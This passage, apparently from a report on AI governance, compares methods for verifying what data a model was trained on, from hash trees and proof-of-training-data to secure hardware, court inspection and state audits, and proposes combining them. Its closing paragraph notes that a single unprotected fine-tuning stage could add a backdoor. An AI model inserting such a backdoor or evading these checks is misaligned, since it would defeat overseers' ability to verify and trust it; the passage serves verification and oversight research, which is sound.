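*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory prove claims about their data but typically made general claims that nobody could verify. That still seems true. The last column of the table covers only public evidence that a frontier developer has used the method to support a claim about training data.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Frontier use |
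|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Whether an exact item is on a fixed list | Whoever confirms that the developer trained on the list | Hours of computing | None known |
| Proof-of-learning | That the checked training steps are consistent | A verifier who sees the data and weights | Rerunning part of the training | None known |
| Proof-of-training-data | That the list accounts for most of the training | A verifier who sees the data and weights | About 1.3% of training, plus reruns | None known |
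| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That a given program and dataset produced the model | The cryptography | Far too high for large models | None known |
| Secure hardware | The same, if the program hashes all its data | The chip maker and whoever guards the machines | Low for running models, less certain for training | None known |
| Court inspection | What is in the files the company provides | The experts, and the company's search for files | A lawsuit | OpenAI and Microsoft |
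| State-mandated audit | Whether the developer follows its safety plan | An auditor the developer pays | The auditor's fees and computing | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier claims | The supplier | Mostly clerical work | None known |

The methods work better together. A developer could publish a root before training, run an approved program on secure hardware, and let an auditor search the committed data for near-copies. The root would stop the developer from changing the list afterwards, the hardware would link the list to the model, and the auditor would catch copies that the hashes miss. The auditor could also compare the computing power recorded for the run with the amount the listed data should have needed, which might reveal a large amount of extra training.

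Reinforcement learning would complicate this, but probably less than it complicates Choi's method. Nobody could commit to the model's attempts and their scores beforehand, but the secure program could hash them as it produced them. The developer would still have to run every stage of training inside the protected system, because a single unprotected stage of fine-tuning would be enough to add a backdoor.
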